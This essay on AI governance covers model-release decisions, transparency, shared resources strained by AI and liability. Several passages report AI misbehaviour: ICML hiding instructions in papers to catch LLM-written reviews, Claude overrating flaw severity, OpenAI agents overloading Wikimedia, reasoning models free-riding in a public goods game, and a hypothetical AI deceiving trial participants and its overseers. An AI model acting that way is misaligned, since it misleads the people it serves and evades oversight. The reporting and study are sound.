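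One historical example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a couple of dozen rabbits into Australia in 1859 and reportedly thought that a few could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits before him. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

Keeping a dangerous model out of circulation is a weakest-link good, since a single developer can defeat the effort by releasing it. The developer that does so sincerely believes the release is a good idea and isn't worried that the others will fail to do their part. So a refund guarantee wouldn't help, and the developer needs a reason to doubt its own judgement.

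One reason is that its decision matters only if the other four have all decided against release. Otherwise, a similar model will be available anyway. Suppose such a model is as likely to be safe as harmful, and each developer judges correctly nine times out of ten. A developer that thinks the model is safe would normally be 90% sure. But if the other four all think it is harmful, the chance that it is safe is only about one in 730.

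Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious each person should be in an example where the true value of acting and the error in each person's estimate both have a standard deviation of 1. If only one person can act, they should do so if their estimate is above zero. If two people can act, each should do so only if their estimate is above 0.54, and if four can, only if it is above 1. In practice, developers can't measure the value of a release this precisely. Competitors may be holding back a similar model only to protect their profits, so it is better to ask them what they found than to infer much from the fact that they haven't released one.

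### What a vote can and can't fix

The developers could also agree to release a model only if most of them approve. A majority of five would approve a harmful release only if at least three made the same mistake, and the chance of that is about 0.9%. But a vote can also block a good release. The table compares three rules.

| Who decides | Chance that a harmful release goes ahead | Chance that the group blocks a good release, if each developer wrongly opposes it 10% of the time | The same, if each wrongly opposes it 40% of the time |
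|---|---|---|---|
| **Any one developer** | 41% | 0.001% | 1% |
| **A majority of five** | 0.9% | 0.9% | 32% |
| **All five together** | 0.001% | 41% | 92% |

The last column might describe developers that lose business when a competitor gives its model away. In the bottom row, the same curse works in reverse, and the most pessimistic developer decides for everyone. This could happen to a safety paper with authors at five companies if each company's lawyers can block publication.

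These figures assume that the developers make their mistakes independently. Suppose that half of each developer's 10% chance of error comes from a flaw in a test that all five use. Without a vote, the chance of a harmful release falls to about 27%, because the developers tend to make mistakes at the same time. But a vote reduces it only to about 5%. Developers should therefore test a model in different ways and write down their conclusions before comparing them.

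It also matters who votes. If only developers that could release such a model can vote, the vote excludes any developer that thought the model too dangerous to build, which biases the result towards release. Bostrom and colleagues raise this problem and ask whether the people a release would affect should vote too. They also see a case for excluding anyone who intends to go ahead whatever the result. A vote by AI companies on a competitor's product could also break competition law, so an independent body would be a safer judge.

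Scientists have sometimes restrained themselves. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms. The pause held until participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on safety guidelines in February 1975. After two later studies raised fears about biological weapons, a group of scientific journals began screening papers for information that people could misuse. National laws can also restrict releases within a country, but they may only shift the problem to the international level, since the most permissive country can then decide for all the others by allowing a release.

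Critics reply that progress often depends on people who ignore their colleagues. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most others with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, defends unilateral action and says people tend to mention the curse when they want to stop someone else. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes of unilateral action better than its failures, and that Ellsberg might have won a vote that included outsiders. His colleagues' opinions were also far from independent, because they worked for the government that the papers embarrassed. The argument for a vote is therefore weaker for whistleblowing than for releasing a dangerous model.

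### How open AI developers are

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their main models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used for training, and how people used the models after release.

The fall is hard to interpret because the 2025 edition scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* warns that the criteria also changed. Adding companies doesn't explain why Meta's own score fell from 60 to 31, but the new criteria might explain part of that drop.

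The differences between companies are easier to trust. The 13 companies formed three clusters, scoring about 75, 35 and 15, with IBM at the top, according to Stanford University (2025). Companies that sell mainly to other businesses were much more open. They earned about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing how they built their models, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Perhaps business customers ask more questions before they buy. If so, disclosure brings these companies a private reward, and large buyers such as governments could extend it by asking every supplier for the same information.

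Companies have also become more reluctant to publish research. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and computing power, and gave both competition and safety as reasons. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back some "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months.

Yet companies continue to give away capable models. In October 2026 the French company Mistral released the weights (the trained parameters) of its trillion-parameter Large 4, and on 1 December Amazon released Ergo. A model that anyone can download may still come with little information about how its developer made it. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* lists the models behind developers' 2025 transparency scores, including IBM's Granite 3.3 and Meta's Llama 4. Both were available to download,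 but IBM had the highest score and Meta scored 31.

A company can profit from a model that people can get for free. Amazon (2026) explains that it released Ergo openly because customers wanted to run a model on their own hardware or adapt it with their own data. But Amazon also sells access to Ergo through its cloud service, and the fastest version runs on Amazon's own chips, as Millward (2026) reports in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*.

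Amazon's test results also suggest that withholding a model may keep an ability scarce for only about one generation in coding, and perhaps longer in science. On software tasks from Amazon's own businesses, Ergo scored 65%, behind Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at 85% but ahead of the best closed models of the previous generation, and well ahead of Mistral Large 4 at 39%. On a benchmark of scientific work, the best open-weight model in the comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 36%, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 68%.

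### The redacted evidence about Anthropic

Sometimes the facts that would warn the public would also help competitors. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that from August to October 2026, Anthropic gave METR, an independent evaluator, benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and interviews with its researchers. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from using AI in the research.

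Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

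The missing evidence matters because the estimate is so uncertain. Brinsa reports that METR's team wouldn't have been surprised by a speed-up of only 1.3 times, or of 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the redactions also covered the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration. A government deciding how urgently to act would especially want that analysis. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report, and suggests that Congress demand the full version.

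An earlier episode shows what outsiders can miss when they read only the public version of a report. Brinsa reports that in August, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research significantly but had not yet doubled its pace. METR read a fuller private version, which gave a best estimate of just below a twofold speedup and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. From one of Anthropic's main indicators, METR calculated a speedup of 1.97. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

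The British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR report. Anthropic refused on 4 December. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a letter on the company's behalf, White (2026) accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify and called this "a trade-off". The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day in a letter with the same title. He recognised the case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

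Withholding information from competitors protects Anthropic's business. Doing so may also benefit everyone else if AI is advancing too fast, so the redactions alone don't show which reason matters more. Byrne's request is a useful test because a parliamentary committee doesn't train AI models. Anthropic could still worry about leaks, but it could reduce that risk by letting a few committee members read the report at its offices.

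Redactions could also expire. Details of how Anthropic trained a model in October 2026 will be much less useful to competitors a year later, when they will probably have found similar methods. An evaluator's contract could require the company to publish redacted evidence after 12 months unless an independent reviewer agreed that it was still dangerous. That would be too late to guide decisions in 2026, but outsiders could check whether METR had judged the evidence well, and companies would have less reason to redact things just because they were embarrassing.

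### The case for openness and the case for restraint

Supporters of openness object to treating secrecy as the safe choice. When a model's weights are public, researchers anywhere can look for faults inside it and repeat one another's experiments on the same version, whereas a company can change or withdraw a model it hosts before anyone has checked a worrying result. Open weights also let a hospital use AI without sending patients' records to another company, and let people adapt a model to a language that its developer ignored.

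The most serious argument from advocates of open release is that, if a few companies host every capable model, those companies and the governments that can pressure them will decide who may use AI and for what. That concentration of power could be as hard to reverse as a dangerous release.

One argument for restraint is that withholding a model leaves the developer free to publish it later, whereas publication can't be undone. Users can retrain their copies of a published model to remove the safeguards, and the developer can't see how they use those copies. Attackers can also apply techniques invented after the model's release.

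Suppose an open release would bring benefits worth 10 in the first year and 30 after that, with a 10% chance of also causing harm worth 300. Releasing the model now is worth 10 on average. Waiting a year gives up the first 10, but if tests during that year are certain to reveal any danger, waiting is worth 27, because the developer avoids the harm and has a 90% chance of getting the later 30. If the tests have a chance *d* of revealing the danger, waiting is worth 27*d*, so it is better than releasing now only if *d* is above about 37%. If nobody learns anything during the year, waiting is worth nothing. A developer that delays a release for safety should therefore be able to say what it will test in the meantime.

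The case for restraint is weaker if people can already download an equally capable model, because another one adds little danger. But small additions accumulate. If each of ten releases makes attacks 5% more effective than the last, together they make them 63% more effective, though each developer can truthfully say that its own model changed little. A standards body could prevent this by comparing new models with those available on a fixed date, and moving the date only when defences have improved.

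### Between full release and secrecy

Most decisions don't have to be all or nothing.

| Choice | What outsiders gain | If it proves to be a mistake | When it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full release** | They can study, run and change the model or repeat the research | Nobody can recall the copies | The release adds little to what attackers already have |
| **Delayed or staged release** | They get a weaker or hosted version first, or the full version later | The developer can stop before the next stage | Testing or better defences could reduce the danger |
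| **Access for vetted researchers** | A few people can examine it closely | The developer can end access, but can't undo a leak | The work needs outside checking but would be dangerous in the wrong hands |
| **Findings without methods** | They learn the result but can't repeat the work | The news is out, but copying the work is still difficult | People need the warning, and the details would mainly help attackers or competitors |

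OpenAI released its GPT-2 language model in stages in 2019, publishing the smallest version in February and the largest in November, and watching for misuse in between. In August, two young researchers published their own copy of the largest version, so the decision to release it was no longer only OpenAI's. The model turned out to be fairly harmless, but the episode shows why a plan for staged release should include other people who could build the same model.

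A developer can also begin by offering a model only on its own servers. In the example above, suppose this brings half the first year's benefits and, if the model is dangerous, causes a tenth of the harm before the developer withdraws it. If the developer is certain to discover any danger during the year, and publishes the weights only if it finds none, the plan is worth 29, slightly more than keeping the model private for the year. Real use may also reveal dangers that tests miss.

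If a company decides which researchers get vetted access, it can favour friendly ones, so an independent body should choose the researchers under published rules. They also need the right to publish unfavourable results, once someone has checked the results for details that would help an attacker.

When findings are published without methods, readers have to trust whoever saw the evidence. A second evaluator with the same access could make that trust more reasonable, especially if it reached its conclusions before seeing the first evaluator's. Even a result published without methods can help competitors. METR's estimate gives every other developer reason to think that using AI for research is worthwhile, although it doesn't explain how Anthropic does it.

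A developer can combine these choices for a single model. It could publish its safety test results and let vetted researchers study the weights on the day it launches the model on its own servers. It could describe the training data six months later, when that would help competitors less, and release the weights publicly once software maintainers had fixed the flaws the model could exploit. It might never publish the questions it used to test whether the model could help with biological weapons.

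## How to protect shared resources that AI systems strain

Maintainers of free software have to spend time on each bug report. AI has made it much easier to write such reports, copy web pages and produce research papers. It has done less to reduce the burden of dealing with the results, which falls largely on volunteers and charities.

Suppose 20 companies copy pages from the same online archive. An extra million requests is worth $1,000 to the company that sends them, but slows the archive enough to cost the 20 companies $4,000 in total, or $200 each. The company comes out $800 ahead, so it sends them even if it isn't racing the others. If all 20 do the same, each gains $1,000 and loses $4,000.

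### Volunteer attention

Phones, cars and televisions all contain curl, a free program for moving data over the internet. In September 2025 its seven-person security team was getting three or four reports of possible flaws a week, according to curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). AI models had made up many of the reports curl received that year. Stenberg dissects one in his slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). It described a function that didn't exist and a crash that never happened. Because curl paid a reward, or bug bounty, for valid reports, people could submit an AI model's guesses for a chance at the money and lose almost nothing if they were wrong.

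Stenberg first tried to keep these reports out. According to LWN, a news site about free software, he asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Anyone he banned could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped, but not enough. On 1 February 2026 curl stopped paying for reports.

In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg writes that the invented reports stopped being a problem in March. Ending the rewards may have helped, but it is hard to say how much, because AI models were also getting better at finding real faults. The number of reports kept rising anyway. By May, curl was getting more than one a day, four or five times the 2024 rate (Stenberg, *The pressure*, 2026). In October, about ten a day arrived for several days in a row, according to his weekly newsletter of 24 October 2026.

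Most of the new reports are accurate, which makes them harder to deal with. The team can close a false report quickly, but for a real flaw it has to work out whether anyone is in danger, write a fix, find out when the flaw appeared and publish a warning. According to Stenberg's slides, each report takes hours to days. At four hours each, ten reports a day would keep five people busy full time.

People often tell Stenberg to ignore anything that involves AI. In *ignore the slop* (2026), he replies that this would leave users exposed to real flaws, which attackers can find with the same AI models. His project can't dismiss minor flaws either, because the system that assigns public reference numbers to flaws allows appeals, and someone else would register the flaws.

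Since 26 October, curl has handled vulnerability reports of low and medium severity in public so that outsiders can help check them and write fixes. Stenberg (2026) concedes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that each report takes as much work as before and that attackers get slightly longer to exploit a weakness. curl therefore keeps serious flaws private until a fix is ready, as in the coordinated disclosure described earlier.

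Meanwhile, curl had signed up for OSS Scanner, a free Anthropic service that looks for security flaws in open-source projects. On 5 November, the service sent curl a single email listing 45 suspected flaws. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the curl team judged five to be vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and 36 to be ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and one had the problem backwards, so its suggested fix would have created the weakness it described. Nearly two weeks later, 11 of the bugs were still unfixed. Stenberg thinks the reports were high quality but says curl may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

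Anthropic's records show a similar bottleneck across hundreds of projects. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examines the public ledger of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to find flaws in important software. On 2 November Anthropic reported 37,966 findings, but the ledger listed only 217 as fixed. Over the previous two months, findings had grown by nearly 12,000 and fixes by 15. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that another 4,866 flaws had reached maintainers but were not listed as fixed.

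Comparing 217 with 37,966 makes the maintainers look slower than they are, because nobody had told them about most of the findings. Anthropic (2026) counts 629 fixes for 5,087 reports to 680 projects, or about 12%. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never replied. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws. Many of the reports were recent. Still, maintainers had several thousand unfixed reports on either count, and Anthropic had sent 3,225 of its reports without an outside check.

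Poorly sorted reports add to maintainers' work. Anthropic later found that many of its reports duplicated others it had sent, and its *About this dashboard* (2026) says it stopped counting the duplicates. The company's model, Claude, also exaggerates the severity of what it finds, and maintainers can't tell what to fix first if nearly everything is marked urgent. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) reports that, among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%.

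Maintainers also have to review the code people submit. In a Linux Foundation survey, 234 maintainers and contributors estimated that about one in four proposed changes was low-quality or AI-generated. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that on projects with more than 50 contributors the estimate was close to a third, and burnout was the maintainers' main concern. The waste is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because the survey question grouped good AI-assisted code with low-quality code.

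Some of the load may be temporary. In a comment on Stenberg's April post, a developer of HAProxy, a program that spreads traffic between servers, said that AI was clearing a backlog of old bugs, some more than ten years old, and that there might be fewer reports afterwards. In October, Stenberg expected no decrease for at least several months.

### The open web

The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, can serve popular pages cheaply from copies stored near its readers. Crawlers, programs that copy pages automatically, also request obscure pages that are stored only on the central servers. In April 2025 Wikimedia said that bots accounted for about 35% of page views but 65% of its most expensive traffic.

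In October 2026 Wikimedia reported that OpenAI's agents had sent it millions of automated requests. They had also sent hundreds of thousands of queries to a service that lets anyone search Wikidata, Wikimedia's free database of facts. Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026) says the traffic may have contributed to an outage in May, when half of outside queries timed out and six servers gave answers more than 20 hours out of date. Wikimedia hasn't established that the agents caused the outage. When the service fails, researchers and librarians lose access along with the programs that overloaded it.

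Wikipedia can also lose future editors and donors when fewer people visit it, since some readers become contributors. Google's AI summaries reduced visits to Wikipedia from searches by about 5%, according to a University of Washington paper that Southern (2026) describes in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*. Google disputes the measure.

Many sites have responded by blocking crawlers. The usual tool is robots.txt, a file in which a site asks crawlers to avoid some or all of its pages. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined 14,000 web domains and found that new restrictions had closed off about 5% of the text in C4, a widely used training dataset, in a single year. Among the most important and actively maintained sources in C4, the figure was 28%. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that the share of reputable news sites blocking at least one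 AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to almost 60% in May 2025. Only about 9% of misinformation sites did so. Blocking may therefore leave AI models with worse sources. It also mainly affects companies that respect robots.txt, since crawlers can ignore the file.

Websites can instead charge AI companies for access to their content. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which carries traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers and let some sites set a price for each page a crawler copied. Wikimedia sells companies a separate high-volume feed of its content.

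Suppose serving crawlers costs a site $200 per million pages. A company that copies all 50 million of the site's pages every month costs it $10,000 a month. If the site charges crawlers that rate and only 5% of the pages have changed since last month, the company can save $9,500 by copying just those. But a historian who needs the whole site once would have to pay $10,000.

### Peer review

Before a conference accepts a research paper, other researchers check it, usually for free. The NeurIPS conference received about 9,500 papers in 2020 and more than 21,500 in 2025. The popularity of AI research explains much of the growth, but AI also speeds up writing papers more than checking them.

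The evidence that AI is used to write peer reviews is stronger than the evidence of large numbers of AI-written papers. Liang and colleagues estimated in 2024 that language models had written or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews for several AI conferences. In late 2025 Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI text, examined reviews and papers submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference. It classed 21% of the reviews, but only about 1% of the papers, as entirely AI-generated. The two studies used different methods, so the gap between their figures doesn't measure growth exactly.

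A reviewer who has an AI model write their reviews still gets careful reviews of their own papers from others. To catch such reviewers, the organisers of ICML 2026, a large AI conference, hid instructions in the papers they sent out, so that a language model given a paper would put certain phrases in its review. They caught about 500 reviewers who had used AI after agreeing not to, and rejected 497 papers connected with them. The trick will probably work less well now that reviewers know about it.

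Another conference, IJCAI, introduced a $100 fee in 2026 for papers that share an author with another submission, and set the money aside to support reviewing. If a paper needs four reviews of five hours each, the fee comes to only $5 per hour of expert time. It might deter someone from submitting ten hasty papers, but not from submitting a second serious one. AAAI instead tried to increase the supply of reviews by giving papers an unscored AI-written review in addition to the human ones.

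### Ostrom's principles

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who later won a Nobel prize, studied fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that their users had managed successfully for generations. *Governing the Commons* (1990) lists eight principles that the lasting ones had in common:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit more also contribute more.
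3. The people who must follow the rules can help to change them.
4. Monitors watch how much people use, and answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and grow with repeated or serious breaches.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. Governments let users make their own rules.
8. Large systems consist of smaller groups within bigger ones.

In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule dating from 1517 allowed each villager to send only as many cows to the shared summer pasture as he could feed through the winter. The rule tied each villager's use of the pasture to the winter feed he had to provide himself, and neighbours could check compliance by counting the cows. A conference could similarly let people submit only as many papers as they were prepared to review.

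The table applies the three principles that AI makes hardest to follow.

| Remedy | Can it tell who is inside the boundary? | Can others see overuse? | Can the penalty grow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Banning people who send curl invented reports** | No, a new account is free | Only after someone has read the report | No, and a banned person can return |
| **robots.txt** | Only if crawlers say who they are | Partly, from server records | It has no penalty |
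| **Charging for each page copied** | Only if crawlers say who they are | Yes, by counting pages | Yes, the price can rise with use |
| **Rejecting the papers of reviewers who break the rules** | Yes, reviewers use their own names | Sometimes, with hidden instructions | Yes, though ICML went straight to a severe one |

Peer review most resembles the villages Ostrom studied, because researchers use their own names and expect to submit again next year. The web resembles them least, because one operator can spread its requests over thousands of internet addresses, each of which looks like a new visitor. Warning one address has no effect if the operator stops using it.

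Graduated penalties only work if a crawler has an identity that its operator doesn't want to lose. Crawlers can identify themselves by attaching a digital signature to each request. A site might allow a newly registered crawler 1,000 pages an hour and raise the limit to 100,000 after a month of good behaviour. An operator that misbehaved could register again, but it would spend another month at the lower limit.

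Wikipedia already requires anyone who edits with a bot to disclose it and get the community's approval, as InternetUA's *Wikimedia звинуватила AI-агентів OpenAI у мільйонах запитів до своїх платформ* (2026) notes. Requiring approval from everyone who only wants to read a page would be impractical.

Some sites instead require each anonymous visitor's computer to solve a small puzzle. A one-second puzzle hardly bothers a reader, but a crawler that had to solve one for each of 50 million pages would need about 580 days of computing. The crawler's operator can split that work among many machines, so the puzzle makes crawling more expensive without preventing it. People with old phones, or browsers that can't run the puzzle, may be unable to use the site.

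Anthropic's scanner does better on the third principle, since projects choose whether to join. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that people had been able to review only about 6,000 of its 29,000 candidate flaws, so the company understands that human review is the bottleneck. But opting in does not by itself let a project control how many reports it receives. If curl could have limited Anthropic to five reports a week, the 45 would have arrived over nine weeks, with the most serious first.

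Handling reports in public helps with monitoring. In *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg (2026) describes the labels that show which reports curl is still assessing and how severe it judged the others to be. Anyone can follow the process, and a reporter with a good argument can ask the team to reconsider. This also lets curl settle disputes with little effort.

### When language models share a fishery

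AI agents may soon make many of these decisions themselves. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation that tests whether they can share a resource without destroying it. Five agents, all using the same language model, live beside a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately decide how much to catch. They then learn what everyone caught and can discuss it. The remaining fish double in number before the next month, up to the lake's limit. GovSim also includes similar scenarios with a shared pasture and with factories that pollute.

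When the lake is full, the stock recovers completely if each agent catches 10 tons a month. If each takes 12 tons, the stock falls to 80 tons the next month and 40 the month after, and the agents then empty the lake. If only one takes 12 and the others keep to 10, the lake still runs out in the fifth month. The greedy agent catches less than 60 tons in total, whereas it would have caught 120 over a year if it had also kept to 10. So even a selfish agent should hold back if it can foresee the collapse and trusts the others to hold back too.

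Most models couldn't keep the shared resource from running out. A run counted as a success if the resource lasted 12 months, and even the best model succeeded in fewer than 54% of runs. Letting agents talk to each other reduced overuse by roughly a fifth. Results also improved when agents were told what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable amount.

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) repeated parts of the experiment and added newer models, including DeepSeek-V3. Large models could sustain the resource with or without the extra prompt, while smaller ones failed without it. In mixed groups, the stronger models led the weaker ones to behave more like them. These results suggest that many of the original failures came from poor foresight, which better models could correct.

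Better reasoning doesn't guarantee cooperation, though. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, put agents in a public goods game where they could pay to punish or reward one another. Some ordinary language models cooperated consistently, but reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 often chose to free-ride. They may have analyzed the game better and concluded that free-riding was in their own interest.

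These models are old by the standards of late 2026, so their exact survival rates are weak evidence about current agents. The setting is also unusually favourable, because the same five agents meet every month, know what each of them took and can talk about it. A crawler usually has no information about which other crawlers are visiting a site or how close the site's servers are to failing. The site could provide some, for example by publishing its current load and a sustainable number of requests for each visitor. This would resemble the prompt that helped in GovSim.

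### A procedure for someone who runs a shared resource

Suppose a charity runs an archive that can serve 100 million requests a month but is getting 120 million.

1. **Measure the load.** The charity finds that people account for 30 million requests, six identified crawlers for 60 million and unidentified programs for 30 million. It should look at peaks as well as averages. In May curl received 18 reports in one day, which Stenberg's newsletter of 18 May 2026 compares to two months' worth two years earlier. A software project should also count hours of work, since a valid report usually takes longer than an invented one. Measurement can harm legitimate users if the archive mistakes a library or an office, where hundreds of people share one internet address, for a single greedy program. Detailed records of what people read can also frighten some of them away.

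2. **Identify the users.** The archive asks crawlers to register and sign their requests, while leaving ordinary reading anonymous. Registration can exclude small research groups without the staff to set it up, and people who have good reason to hide their names. Someone reporting a flaw in their employer's software, for instance, may need to stay anonymous.

3. **Set limits.** A limit of 5 million requests for each of the six crawlers brings the total down to 90 million. A fixed limit can stop a university from preserving a full copy of the archive, so the charity needs a quick way to grant exceptions. In October curl reduced the number of proposed code changes that any contributor may have open at once to two. Nobody can swamp the reviewers alone under that rule, but an expert with five good fixes has to wait as long as a beginner with five bad ones.

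4. **Charge or ration.** The archive now has 10 million requests to spare. If it sells them for $500 a million, it earns $5,000 a month. Rationing by need may be fairer, but then someone has to judge the applications. A software project could ask for a $20 deposit with each report and return it if the problem was genuine. This would discourage invented reports, but only four of Anthropic's 45 reports to curl described no real problem, so Anthropic would have lost just $80. To reduce the burden of valid reports, the project could ask large companies to pay for the time each one takes, or to send a tested fix with it. Even a refundable deposit can turn away a student with no bank card, so people with a record of good reports should be exempt.

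5. **Fund upkeep.** The charity can spend the $5,000 on another server. In *The pressure*, Stenberg asks companies that rely on curl to pay for support contracts, which would let the project employ more developers. Zorz (2026), in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, reports a similar concern about other projects, many of which have no reliable money for maintenance. The danger is that paying customers' problems come first and everyone else's wait. A project can reduce it by taking small contributions from many companies and reserving some of its developers' time for faults that affect users who pay nothing.

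## How to make developers bear the costs they put on others

A website's owner can block a crawler or charge for access. Most people whom an AI model might harm have never dealt with its developer, and they can't block the harm or charge the developer for it.

Suppose a release earns its developer $10 million and carries a 1% chance of doing $1.5 billion in harm to outsiders. Taking care would cost the developer $4 million and cut that chance by two-thirds. The harm would average $15 million without care and $5 million with it. The table shows the developer's average result.

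| | Releases without care | Releases with care |
|---|---|---|
| **No liability** | 10 | 6 |
| **Pays for all the harm** | −5 | 1 |
| **Liable for all the harm, but owns only 300** | 7 | 5 |

The middle row also shows the net result for everyone together, so the careful release is worth making and the careless one isn't. The developer skips care without liability, but takes care and nets 1 under full liability. If it owns only 300, it skips care again, because a court can't collect more than that, and care reduces its average payment only from 3 to 1. It would need at least 600 at stake for care to be worth the cost. Lawyers call a firm in this position judgment-proof.

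### Taxes, bargaining and minimum standards

The economist Arthur Pigou proposed in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) that governments tax an activity by the harm it does to others. A tax of 15 on the careless release and 5 on the careful one would give the developer the same incentives as full liability. A flat tax of 5 on every release wouldn't, since the developer would keep 5 without care and only 1 with it. The government therefore has to estimate each release's risk in advance. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) explains why estimating the risk is harder for AI than for climate change. A ton of carbon dioxide does roughly the same damage whoever emits it, but the risk of an AI release is hard to know. However, people can often trace an AI harm to the system that caused it, while nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular ton of carbon dioxide.

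Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that the parties may not need a tax. In the example, care is worth 10 to outsiders and costs the developer 4, so the outsiders could pay the developer 7 to take care and both sides would gain. If outsiders instead had the right to forbid the release, the developer could offer them up to 6 for permission to release carefully, which is more than the 5 in harm they would expect. Either way, the developer takes care, and the law only determines who pays whom. But this assumes that bargaining costs nothing. If 10 million people share the risk, care is worth about $1 to each of them, and each would rather let the others pay. Bargaining is more realistic between a data centre's owner and a small town.

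A minimum standard could require care. The developer would then net 6, while outsiders would still bear an average of 5. This works for the release in the example, but it would also allow a release that earned only 7. Its developer would net 3, and the developer and outsiders together would lose an average of 2.

| Method | What someone has to know | What someone has to enforce |
|---|---|---|
| **Tax** | The average harm from each release, in advance | Payment, and checks on whether the developer took care |
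| **Bargaining** | Who is at risk, and who has the right to do what | The contract |
| **Liability** | Who caused the harm and how large it was, afterwards | A judgment against a firm that can pay it |
| **Compulsory insurance** | The risk, well enough for an insurer to set a price | Proof of cover, and the insurer's ability to pay |
| **Minimum standard** | Which precautions work and are worth their cost | Inspections and penalties |

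### What victims have to prove

Under American law, a victim usually has to prove negligence, meaning that the developer failed to take a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the harm. Weil, a law professor, points out in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that not building the system doesn't count as such a precaution. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm even if it was careful. American law already applies this rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger, the examples Weil gives in *Your AI Breaks It?*.

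Strict liability also rewards research into better precautions. A developer can usually avoid a finding of negligence by following established practice, so it gains little in court from inventing a better precaution. Under strict liability, it has to pay for every accident, so it keeps whatever the invention saves in damages.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes their models cause. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that in April OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would instead protect developers from some lawsuits over disasters. The protection would apply if the developer hadn't caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. In the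 example, such protection would bring back the table's top row, in which the developer loses 4 by taking care.

European law falls in between. European Union countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a directive that makes a company liable, even if it wasn't at fault, when an AI agent sold under its brand injures someone. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the directive doesn't cover lost money and that JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear their AI agent's losses. The European Commission withdrew a separate directive on AI liability. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) interviews a member of the European Parliament about the gaps this left, including who is responsible when several companies contribute to one system. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers were split in October over bringing such rules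 back.

### Collecting before the catastrophe

Strict liability doesn't help if the developer can't pay. Weil proposes making developers pay earlier. When a system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could have caused a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victims' losses.

In one of Weil's examples, an AI system runs a drug trial, tricks people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. If 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, ordinary compensation totals $10 million. Suppose the jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, which would be divided among the participants, giving each another $20 million.

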